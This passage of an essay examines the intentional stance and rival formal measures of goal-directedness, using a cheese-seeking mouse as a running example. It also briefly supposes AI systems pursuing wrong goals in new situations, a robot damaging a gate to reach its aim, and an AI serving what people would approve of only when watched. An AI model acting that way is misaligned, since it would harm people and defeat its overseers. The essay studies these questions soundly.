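Single cells only turn on and off, so none of them moves, but a certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells down and 100 across, without using the basic rule to update all the cells around it 400 times. This shortcut is riskier than applying the rule, because other patterns may get in the way. A shape called an eater, for example, can destroy a glider in four steps.

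Mathematicians have proved that Life patterns can form a universal computer, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about Life, calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Someone who knew only the basic rule could predict this pattern perfectly by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realized that it was playing chess could work out White's best move and predict which gliders would emerge to signal it. This prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray debris hit the machine, but it would take far less calculation.

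We know all the physics of the Life world, since it consists of the basic rule, and we can see every cell, but a description in terms of moves and aims is still shorter. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires in our own world are real in the same way. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, and hopeless to predict it by following light from the brick to his eye and signals from his eye to his muscles.

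### How much depends on the observer

Suppose that Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is longer and he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. But Brown's rule takes more calculation, and Jones may earn just as much by placing more bets. Which rule is better for someone depends on how much mistakes cost him and how much calculation he can do. But neither of them gets to decide whether his rule makes money. Astrologers see patterns too, and Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling those patterns but not by betting on them.

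In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, jbkjr (2021) concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether an AI system is an agent, but that there is an objective fact about how well the stance predicts the system for a given observer. Once we settle which data to describe, in what vocabulary, and how many errors to tolerate, the answer is fixed. The stance hardly shortens the description of a thermostat, because "it closes the circuit below 20 degrees" is already about as short as a description can be, but it greatly shortens the description of a good chess program.

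The choice of vocabulary still leaves room for abuse. With an elaborate enough code, we could read a game of chess into the dust on a windowsill, but all the information about the game would come from the code. Millhouse (2021) therefore proposes a different test: a system properly has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into it. Neither test gives agency a sharp boundary, since savings can be of any size.

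### Martians and rival interpretations

Robert Nozick suggested a difficulty for Dennett. Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone would see us as engineers see thermostats, so it seems that from their point of view we would have no beliefs or goals. In that case, being an agent would only mean being too complicated for the observer to predict from physics.

In *True Believers*, Dennett replies that such Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors and still miss a real regularity. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. The Martians would miss this regularity if they didn't see what all those movements have in common. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman says on the phone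 that her husband is coming home early with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will bring two people and a bottle to the house. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the car's path through every junction, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

This shows that the pattern exists even if the Martians can do without it. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology* that a purely physical reasoner would be led to the pattern anyway. They imagine a scientist with no notion of minds who watches a ball roll down a rough slope and fall, within five seconds, from one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. By then, in over 90 per cent of trials, a small blob on the floor is under the chute the ball falls from. Suppose the blob starts midway between the chutes and never exceeds two centimetres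 a second. It must move five centimetres, and can move at most four in the last two seconds. So she can infer that in those trials it will already be at least a centimetre towards that chute after three seconds.

She has predicted what the blob will do from where it will end up, without knowing anything about its insides. We reason about goals in the same way. If she also learns what can and can't influence the blob, she can improve her predictions by asking what movements would produce the usual outcome in a world different from the actual one. McGregor and Chrisley say that this imagined world plays the role of a belief.

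A harder problem for Dennett is that two different sets of beliefs and goals might fit the same person equally well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree on most things and have predicted her behavior about equally well over the years. But Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he expected her to order the steak and she ordered the lobster. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had her beliefs right. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the differences can be more serious, since Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do.

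Dennett had earlier called the problem practically negligible for human beings, and the thermostat helps to explain why. *True Believers* points out that the same device, attached to a water tank or a train, would regulate the water level or the speed, because hardly anything in it is specifically about heat. Suppose we also gave it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else or to interpret its states in another way. A candle under one sensor would no longer leave us unsure whether its goal was to warm the room or to reach a certain reading, because we could see whether it acted on the sensor or on the sight of shivering people. Similarly, a long coded message is much less likely than a short one to have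 two unrelated solutions that both make sense.

Exact uniqueness is possible if we require the best possible predictions. A note to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's later books, cites a theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. Roughly, among models that predict a process as well as its past allows, the smallest is unique, apart from cases of zero probability. Jones and Brown don't use such models, because they accept errors in exchange for simplicity, and the best possible model of Ella would probably be much too large for either of them to use. With an AI system, two interpretations like theirs might make different predictions only in a new situation, as with the thermostat's room goal and sensor goal, and the disagreement might be about something disastrous. We could then inspect the system's workings to find out which prediction is right, but this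 would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance just when the prediction mattered most.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objects to any definition of intelligence based on behaviour. He argues that two systems could behave alike, and have the same dispositions to behave, but differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour, and store them all in a machine. Whatever we type, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins as ours has and prints the next line. It passes for an intelligent speaker, although it only looks up replies.

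Nobody could build the table, because even with only 20 sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, it would need about 10⁶⁵ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett makes a similar point in *True Believers*. When a system has to cope with slightly more inputs or kinds of action, the complexity of the obvious designs tends to grow by orders of magnitude, so anything compact that copes with a rich environment must be organized in some cleverer way. Good behaviour in a real machine is therefore evidence that it has the right sort of internal organization.

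Block can reply that an impossible machine is still a counterexample to a definition. Dennett's account does seem to imply that the machine has beliefs, at least until the hour is up. That may be less absurd than it sounds, since if we played chess against a table of perfect replies, we would be wise to treat it as a strong opponent that wanted to win. But many people mean more than this by "agent". In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Chris Leong suggests that being predictable from the intentional stance is one aspect of agency and that having the right inner workings is another. He describes a metal ball that seems to pursue something, but only because a magnet controls it. We might predict the ball well by attributing goals to it and still want to say that it has none of its own.

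### Why the prediction should hold in new situations

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah objects that arguments about AI risk cannot be based on this definition, though he accepts that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency. Proponents of those arguments predict that a deployed AI system will do something it has never done before, and that this will lead to human extinction. Their usual explanation is that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal.

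If "goal-directed" means "reliably predictable by the intentional strategy", arguments for AI risk must explain why a system would be predictable in this way. The strategy has worked in the situations we have observed, but none of them involved human extinction, so we need a reason to expect it to keep working when it predicts extinction. Shah says that anyone who accepts the definition should think, "well, I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency". The arguments would need other support, such as details of the mechanism, extrapolation of observed trends, or a system's inductive biases (the kinds of solution its training tends to favour).

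Suppose a robot has kept a warehouse stocked for a year. "It wants the shelves to be full" and "it repeats the routes it learned in training" both predict everything it has done. If a locked gate then blocks the only aisle, the first description predicts that the robot will look for a way round, and perhaps damage the gate, while the second predicts that it will stop. The year of successful predictions gives us no reason to prefer either description. The same problem arises with language models, which people often predict by treating them as helpful assistants.

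jbkjr replied that we can require more of the intentional strategy. A good model of the system's beliefs and goals should also predict correctly in unfamiliar situations. To build one, we would want it to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which means making further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. Those assumptions would explain *why* the predictions carry over to new cases, but the stance would still tell us what we mean by "agent". Shah answered that he agreed with all of this.

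The reply keeps the definition by conceding Shah's point about the arguments. If "predictable" covers only past situations, then calling a system an agent implies nothing about new ones. If it covers new situations as well, then the implication holds, but we can't know that the system is an agent until we have some other reason to expect the strategy to keep working. Dennett had already made a similar point about psychology in *Intentional Systems*, where he wrote that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes rationality without explaining it. A theorist who describes part of the brain as reading a message has assumed intelligence, and must still explain it by finding a mechanism that does the reading.

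A short description that has fitted thousands of varied cases is a better guide to the next case than a long one full of exceptions. This is why we can reasonably expect a strong chess program to play well in a position that has never occurred before. We have less reason for confidence when the new case differs in kind from the old ones. In Dennett's example, an alarm clock is pumped full of liquid helium, and we have to use physics to predict what it will do because knowing what the clock is for no longer helps.

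With people, he thinks we have a further reason to trust the stance, because a long and demanding process of evolution has made us believe and want roughly what we ought to. But this reason applies only in circumstances like those our ancestors faced, as Soares's example of birth control shows. Training an AI system gives us a similar reason, with a similar limit. To predict behavior beyond that limit, we need to know what is inside the system. A system that works out the consequences of its actions may keep pursuing its goal in a situation nobody prepared it for, whereas Block's machine cannot respond after an hour of conversation, however well it has talked until then.

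## A mouse looking for cheese: rival formal measures of goal-directedness

Dennett tied agency to successful prediction without saying how to measure the success. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to turn his idea, or a rival to it, into a score or a test that a computer could apply. A small example shows how their proposals work and where they disagree. A corridor forks, and before each run an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which arm gets a piece of cheese. A mouse comes down the corridor, smells which arm holds the cheese, and turns towards it nine times in ten. Its mistakes are random. How goal-directed is this mouse?

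### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if the smell comes from the left, turn left". An *agent* tries to maximize some function, such as the amount of cheese it gets, and makes mistakes at some rate. An observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, then watches the system and updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever kind made the observed behaviour more likely.

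Suppose we watch ten runs, with the cheese five times on each side, and the mouse makes one mistake. Under the agent hypothesis, the mouse's goal is cheese, and we treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of exactly one mistake is 1/11, and the chance that it falls on this particular run is 1/10, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/110. Under the device hypothesis, no goal ties the turns together, so the mouse has a separate habit for each smell, each with its own unknown error rate. Five correct turns out of five have a probability of 1/6. Four out of five, with the mistake in a given place, have a probability of 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/180. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises from 0.5 to 180/290, or about 0.62. After a hundred runs with ten mistakes, five on each side, it would be about 0.87.

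The agent hypothesis wins because one goal covers both smells, but only narrowly, because the device hypothesis needs just two habits. In a richer world the difference can be much larger, as Orseau and colleagues found when they moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis won by a factor of nearly 300 million. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by any route. When it set out for one balloon and then turned towards another, it looked more like a device until they allowed agents to switch goals.

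The result depends on which devices the observer has thought of. If we add the rule "turn towards the smell", with a single error rate, it predicts the mouse exactly as well as the goal does, and the more weight we give it, the closer the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to one half. To avoid such choices, we could consider every device that a computer program could describe and give shorter programs more weight, but then the advantage of the agent hypothesis could never grow beyond a fixed limit. One of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do, so describing an agent as a device never takes a much longer program than the interpreter plus a description of the goal.

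Penalizing programs for their computing time weakens this problem but creates another. The measure then penalizes devices, but not agents, for planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for describing a goal. This is sensible, but the factor of two is a choice rather than a discovery about agency. They acknowledge this and call the probability subjective.

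### The gain over a blind guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without devices. They ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing blindly, and call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Variables.** Choose what the system decides and what it might care about, here the turn and whether the mouse gets the cheese.
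2. **Models.** For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. At the fork, these are the mice that turn towards the cheese with some fixed probability, whichever side it is on.
3. **Score.** Take the model that best predicts the actual behaviour, average the logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual turn, and subtract the same average for a blind guess.

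The best model of our mouse turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9. Using natural logarithms:

- Best model: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33
- Blind guess: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.33 − (−0.69) ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. In the paper's example, a mouse that turns towards the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0.

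MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse turns correctly in nine of ten runs, the observed sequence is about 40 times as probable under our cheese-seeker's policy as under a coin toss. Under this interpretation, it makes sense that a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.37, since its failures are just as unlikely to be an accident. Anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

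A harder target gives more evidence of goal-directedness, just as it does when we measure optimization in bits. One test used a grid of forty squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 for a goal of one square, but 16.8 for a goal three squares long, which many more policies reach. In a second test, a small neural network searched for the utility function that best explained the policy. The score then stayed between 32 and 36 however long the goal was, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal and so looked as if it was aiming at something narrower. That may be the right description of its behaviour, although nobody had given it the narrower goal.

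Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, bases her measure directly on how rare the achievement is. Roughly, for each possible utility function she takes

bits = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well) − bits needed to describe the utility function

and the system's agency is the highest value that any utility function gives. In a simplified version for the fork, nine correct turns in ten runs earn our mouse about 6.5 bits, as nine heads in ten coins did. If it takes 4 bits to describe the goal of getting the cheese, 2.5 are left.

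The subtraction provides the limit on invented preferences that Yudkowsky's measure needed. A utility function invented to rank our mouse's exact sequence of turns highest gets 10 bits, but writing down the sequence also takes about 10 bits, so the net score is about zero. The simple goal does better with more data. After a hundred runs with ninety correct turns, it gets about 56 bits and still takes 4 to write down.

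The penalty depends on the language used to describe utility functions, though this matters less as the evidence grows. The practical difficulty is more serious. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that calculating Kosoy's measure means finding a maximum over all utility functions and all universal computers.

### Drawing goals at random

Xu and Rivera propose a substitute that is easier to compute. They draw a reward function at random, find a policy that is best or nearly best for it, and repeat. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that this procedure produces it more often than drawing policies directly would.

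Suppose that a mouse lives in a cage with two squares, A and B, and at each step it can stay or move. It has four fixed policies: always stay, always move, settle in A, and settle in B. If we draw policies at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we instead give each square a random reward, the best policy is to settle in the better square, so each settling policy has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have a probability of 0. We can calculate the ratio of the second probability to the first without guessing what the mouse wants. It is 2 for settling in A or B, and 0 for always staying or always moving.

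In another version, only a few squares have a reward. The mouse may have to cross several unrewarded squares to reach a reward, so policies that do well tend to be far-sighted.

This approach can't distinguish goal-directed rules from other rules at the fork. The mouse can go left or right and find cheese or not, so there are four possible outcomes. If each outcome gets its own random reward, "turn towards the cheese" is the best rule a quarter of the time, and so is "always turn left". Every fixed rule has a ratio of 1, because a single choice is too short to show any planning.

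To estimate the ratio in larger worlds, they trained a classifier to distinguish optimized policies from policies drawn at random, using 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed stuck in one state. Policies the classifier rated more goal-directed tended to keep more exits open.

They then applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained two copies on mathematics problems, one using its errors on every token (a word or part of a word) and the other using its errors on one random token in each text. A classifier given the models' *activations*, the numbers passing through the network as it runs, could tell the copies apart. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems by whether their training had used errors on one token, ten tokens or all tokens.

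This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but it's less clear that either trace is goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera rely on an analogy between a reward that a mouse receives only occasionally and an error signal that covers only a few words. But predicting one random word in a text doesn't obviously require looking further ahead than predicting every word.

### Swapping what the turns do

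None of these behavioural scores distinguishes aiming from a lucky accident that is regular enough. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does a perfect job of reducing the flow, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that has set its price to maximize profit, by contrast, would probably charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price.

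Their example is also a mouse looking for cheese. It stands on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice is changed so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing right succeeds with probability only 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese will start to choose left once it has had enough runs to learn about the ice.

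More experiments of this kind can show what the mouse wants. We could make the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts its choices to end up on the right, it must value being there for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. But the proof assumes that every agent chooses optimally after every change, so it doesn't cover an agent like our mouse, which makes mistakes.

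Surprisingly, a thermostat is not an agent under this test. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still close the circuit when it is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, when a program has learned by trial and error and then stopped learning, its training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It also means that the answer depends on what we count as part of the system.

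MacDermott and colleagues also object that the theory doesn't settle which variables are *mechanisms*. The test relies on distinguishing mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is in general, from ordinary events, such as a slip on this run. We can represent the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

### Ideal agents in imaginary mazes

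In 2022, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo asked when we can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden environment in which it is acting well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask a similar question about behaviour alone. For them, an interpretation consists of an imaginary environment and an event in it that counts as success. It is permissible if the system's policy is the best possible one for making success happen at least once. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes.

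They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial, such as one in which nothing the system does affects its chances of success. They also prove that an interpretation can single out a system's policy as the only ideal one if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random.

Our mouse acts at random. If turning towards the cheese gave a better chance of success, an ideal agent would turn that way every time. So the mouse's policy is ideal only in worlds where both turns are equally good, and tossing a coin would be ideal there too. The paper accepts that an ideal agent with limited memory may have to randomize, but an ordinary mistake is not randomization of that kind.

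Their framework also has an odd consequence for beliefs. Say a mouse has a heavy cold and can't tell whether it has just eaten. It thinks the cheese is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, and it wants to get the cheese at least once in two runs. It should go left first and then right, even though it learns nothing from the first run and, by ordinary reasoning, the cheese is still more likely to be on the left. The second choice matters only if the first failed, and in that case the cheese is on the right. An observer could therefore say that the mouse now believes the cheese is on the right. McGregor and colleagues show that a system's attributed beliefs can always change in this way, as if it had learned that it hasn't yet succeeded, so which beliefs we attribute to it depends on the goal we assume it has.

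### Four mice

We can compare the proposals on four mice. The first is the mouse we started with, which we assume would learn to turn the other way if we swapped the effects of its turns. The second behaves identically but only by reflex, so it would never learn. The third has a perfect reflex and always turns towards the smell. The fourth always turns left. The first column gives the probability of "agent" after ten typical runs, calculated as before.

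| Mouse | Probability of "agent" | Gain over a guess, for cheese | Gain over a guess, for the left arm | Changes its policy if turns have different effects | Uniquely ideal under some interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, right 9 times in 10 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Reflex, right 9 times in 10 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0 | No | No |
| Reflex, always right | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0 | No | Yes |
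| Always turns left | 0.01 | 0 | 0.69 | No | Yes |

The learner and the reflex mouse that errs equally often score the same on every measure of actual behaviour, and only the causal test distinguishes them. Shah raised this difficulty about the intentional stance, and quantifying the stance hasn't removed it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that applying their measure to behaviour after interventions might help.

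The mouse that always turns left has no interest in cheese, but it gets the highest possible score when the goal being measured is the left arm. It also ignores everything around it, yet some interpretation makes its policy uniquely ideal, which isn't true of the learner. So the last column can't rank things by how much of an agent they are, and McGregor and colleagues don't intend it to. They ask in what sense even a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, and they leave open whether a true agent needs anything more.

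### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They offer several variations on the mouse example, aimed mainly at MacDermott and colleagues. In one, the maze has no cheese, so every route is equally good and we can't tell wandering at random from trying to get the cheese. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse, and again we can't tell random behaviour from the best possible behaviour. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and draws the mouse in whichever way it goes.

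The definition already covers all three cases. If every policy succeeds equally often, the most random policy with that success rate is a blind guess, so the gain over a blind guess is zero. MacDermott and colleagues had proved a version of this for any outcome that a system cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may cover the stone, but they think the black hole case depends on how we model it, since the mouse does choose between different paths. The choice of model matters less than they suggest, because the score is zero whenever all the paths end equally well. They add that where every behaviour scores zero, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true in the sense that none of them is evidence of a goal.

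A better counterexample is a mouse that searches hard for cheese that isn't there. It scores zero for cheese, like Taylor's explorers looking for a city that nobody built, but surely it has a goal. The causal test handles this case, because we can put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes. We can't do the same for the explorers, but we know what they would do if someone told them where the city was.

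A harder objection is about how finely we should describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it want cheese tomorrow, or cheese without olives? MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. At the fork, where eating the cheese is the only way for the mouse to become less hungry, its scores for getting cheese and for relieving hunger are both 0.37. No number of runs there would separate the two goals, so we would need a new situation, with bread in one arm and cheese in the other.

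If two goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation, some experiment would separate them. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody can run all these experiments, and that we won't have thought of most of the distinctions. Whether this matters depends on which distinctions remain untested. If the mouse will always behave the same way whether it wants cheddar or any hard cheese, the difference is harmless. With a powerful AI system, the untested distinction might be between doing what people want and doing what they would approve of if they were watching.

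The paper's last example has two mice in the maze. They move at the same time and each can see what the other decides, so each decision depends on the other and the causal diagram contains a cycle, which the mathematics behind the score doesn't allow. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B also has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be reasoning the same way about B.

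Part of this difficulty comes from how they describe the case. If the decisions are simultaneous, neither mouse can see the other's before making its own. If the mice react to each other, we can split the encounter into smaller steps, and the circle disappears. Kenton and colleagues also designed their procedure for several agents, and they allow circles among the mechanisms, so each mouse's policy can depend on the other's. The remaining problem, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, is that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A quantity can be well defined even if it is hard to calculate, but the difficulty is still a problem for people who hope to use these measures on real systems.

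Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to a thousand simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that there are so many ways to implement a goal that most goals leave no distinctive mark, though they admit that the classifiers could be at fault. The tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which is hardly pursuing a goal, so we can learn little from the result about networks that plan. It still gives some reason to be careful about Xu and Rivera's method, which could pick up traces of training that have nothing to do with goals.

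Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument from biology. They cite a 2024 study in which mice learned the general structure of a task, and their brain cells tracked how far they had got through it. Such a mouse can reach its goal without a separate representation of the goal for us to find.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead watching how several agents behave together in realistic simulations, without first deciding what counts as a goal. Simulations would be useful, but someone still has to decide what to look for in them. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest looking for persistence, among other things. Persistence was one of Braithwaite and Nagel's two conditions for goal-directedness, so the old questions about which outcomes and which disturbances to count would come up again in the simulation.

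### Relative to what?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue more generally that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, because the features people usually consider essential to agency, such as a boundary and a goal, themselves depend on the frame. The four mice support this view, since whether the reflex mouse is an agent depends on whether we include the evolution that gave it the reflex, and the mouse that always turns left scores 0 or 0.69, depending on the outcome we ask about.

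Agency can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger who walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour, while the train travels at 100, moves at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the platform. Neither is his one real speed, but both are objective, and physics became clearer once people stated which frame they were using. In the same way, anyone who calculates our mouse's score relative to cheese will get 0.37. On this view, the mistake is to leave the frame unstated, so a measure is better if it requires us to state it.

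This is a good reply to the charge that the scores are subjective, but velocity has two advantages over agency. First, we can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding 100. We have no general way of converting a score for cheese into a score for the left arm, though the theorem about earlier and later outcomes is a start. Second, physics treats all steadily moving frames alike, so it doesn't matter which we pick, but the choice matters a great deal for agency. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if we allow goals that concern its own actions, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. Dennett's lectern would also score as well as possible at staying put if we pretended that it had a choice. We have to rule out such frames, and the measures don't include a way to do it.

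The purpose of the measurement helps narrow the choice of frame, since a person guarding a cheese store will ask about cheese. Causal tests narrow it further, because a frame that still predicts the mouse's behavior after we swap the arms of the maze is better than one that doesn't. With both constraints we can reject most of the silly frames, though probably not settle on one.

### Why there are so many measures

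Independent attempts to define computability turned out to be equivalent, but these attempts to define goal-directedness have not. This may only mean that the theory is young. The measures are recent, nearly all the experiments use tiny worlds, and each paper fixes faults in earlier ones. MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer of the causal test with a degree. Their score, Kosoy's measure and the contest between agents and devices all compare how well a goal accounts for behaviour with how well something else does. At the fork, the two cheese scores in the table rank the mice in the same order. Further work might well combine these three measures into one.

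Better mathematics is much less likely to merge the behavioural measures with the causal test, because neither result is a mathematical error. The learner and the reflex mouse get the same behavioural score because they behave the same, while the causal test separates them because it depends on what they would do if things were different. Goal-directedness looks more like the strength of materials in this respect. Glass is harder to scratch than copper, but a hammer blow that shatters glass only dents copper. Engineers measure hardness and toughness separately, and nobody concludes from this that strength is an illusion or that materials science is immature. "Goal-directed" may similarly cover both how much evidence there is that a system aims at something and how readily it finds a new way when the old one fails.

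The suspicion that there is no underlying property deserves more weight than this comparison gives it. Hardness is useful because a scratch test predicts how the material will behave later. MacDermott and colleagues admit that a change of circumstances can change their score, and that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the world. None of the experiments here tested whether a system's score in one environment predicts what it will do in another. If scores didn't carry over, that would be a much better argument against goal-directedness than the number of definitions, which would hardly matter if they did.

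For now, relying on any one of these measures is risky. A storekeeper who ignored the reflex mouse because it doesn't qualify as an agent under one measure would lose his cheese nine times in ten. If he instead used the mouse's score for cheese to predict where to find it, he would be wrong as soon as someone swapped the effects of its turns.

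## Temperature and computation: vague concepts that were made exact

People could tell warm water from cold long before anyone could define temperature, and for well over a century thermometers gave conflicting readings. The rival measures of goal-directedness may be at a similar stage, or they may conflict because there is no single thing to measure. One way to judge which is true is to look at how other vague concepts became exact.

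In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that works better for some theoretical purpose. In his simplest example, zoologists replaced "fish" in its old sense, an animal that lives in water, with a concept he called *piscis*, which Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Whales fall under the old concept but not the new one. Carnap thought that the zoologists had changed the rules for using a word rather than corrected a mistake about whales. They had good reason to, because animals that fit the new concept have much more in common than animals that merely live in water, so zoologists can make many more true generalizations about them.

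Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, applies them to another of Carnap's examples, in which physicists replaced "warmer", as judged by the senses, with temperature:

- **Similarity.** When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules, which refer to thermometers, fix how to use the new concept.
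- **Fruitfulness.** Temperature appears in laws, such as the one that relates it to the pressure and volume of a gas.
- **Simplicity.** Both the rules and the laws are simple.

The old concept doesn't have to be sharp for any of this. Carnap, quoted in De Benedetto (2023), said that it "cannot be given in exact terms" and that we can only make it as clear as possible through examples and informal explanations. This answers part of the objection that people who look for definitions have misunderstood what concepts are like. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks "agent" already has an exact boundary. But we can agree that agency is a loose cluster of features and still propose something more exact for a particular job. We can also leave a vague concept alone until it causes trouble. As Pinder recounts, astronomers had no accepted definition of a planet when they discovered Eris, an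 icy body more massive than Pluto, and couldn't say whether it was the tenth planet. They then adopted a definition that excludes both Eris and Pluto.

Under Carnap's criteria, counterexamples such as the bottle cap and the marble may also matter less. A definition may be no worse for counting a marble in a bowl as a weak optimizer, just as the zoological concept *Piscis* is no worse for excluding whales. But the departure from ordinary usage has to be justified by the generalizations the definition supports. *Piscis* supports many about animals, while the definitions of optimization and goal-directedness have so far supported few about machines.

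Explication also achieves less than formalists hope for. Brun explains that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, though several may be adequate. Temperature and computability are therefore unusual in having definitions that hardly anyone disputes.

### From warm hands to the absolute scale

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) begins the history of temperature with the sense of touch, which is a poor guide. If we hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A *thermoscope*, a tube without a numbered scale in which air or liquid expands when heated, shows that the water is the same temperature for both hands. People trusted thermoscopes partly because they mostly agreed with touch about which things were warmer. They then used thermoscopes to correct touch where the two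 disagreed.

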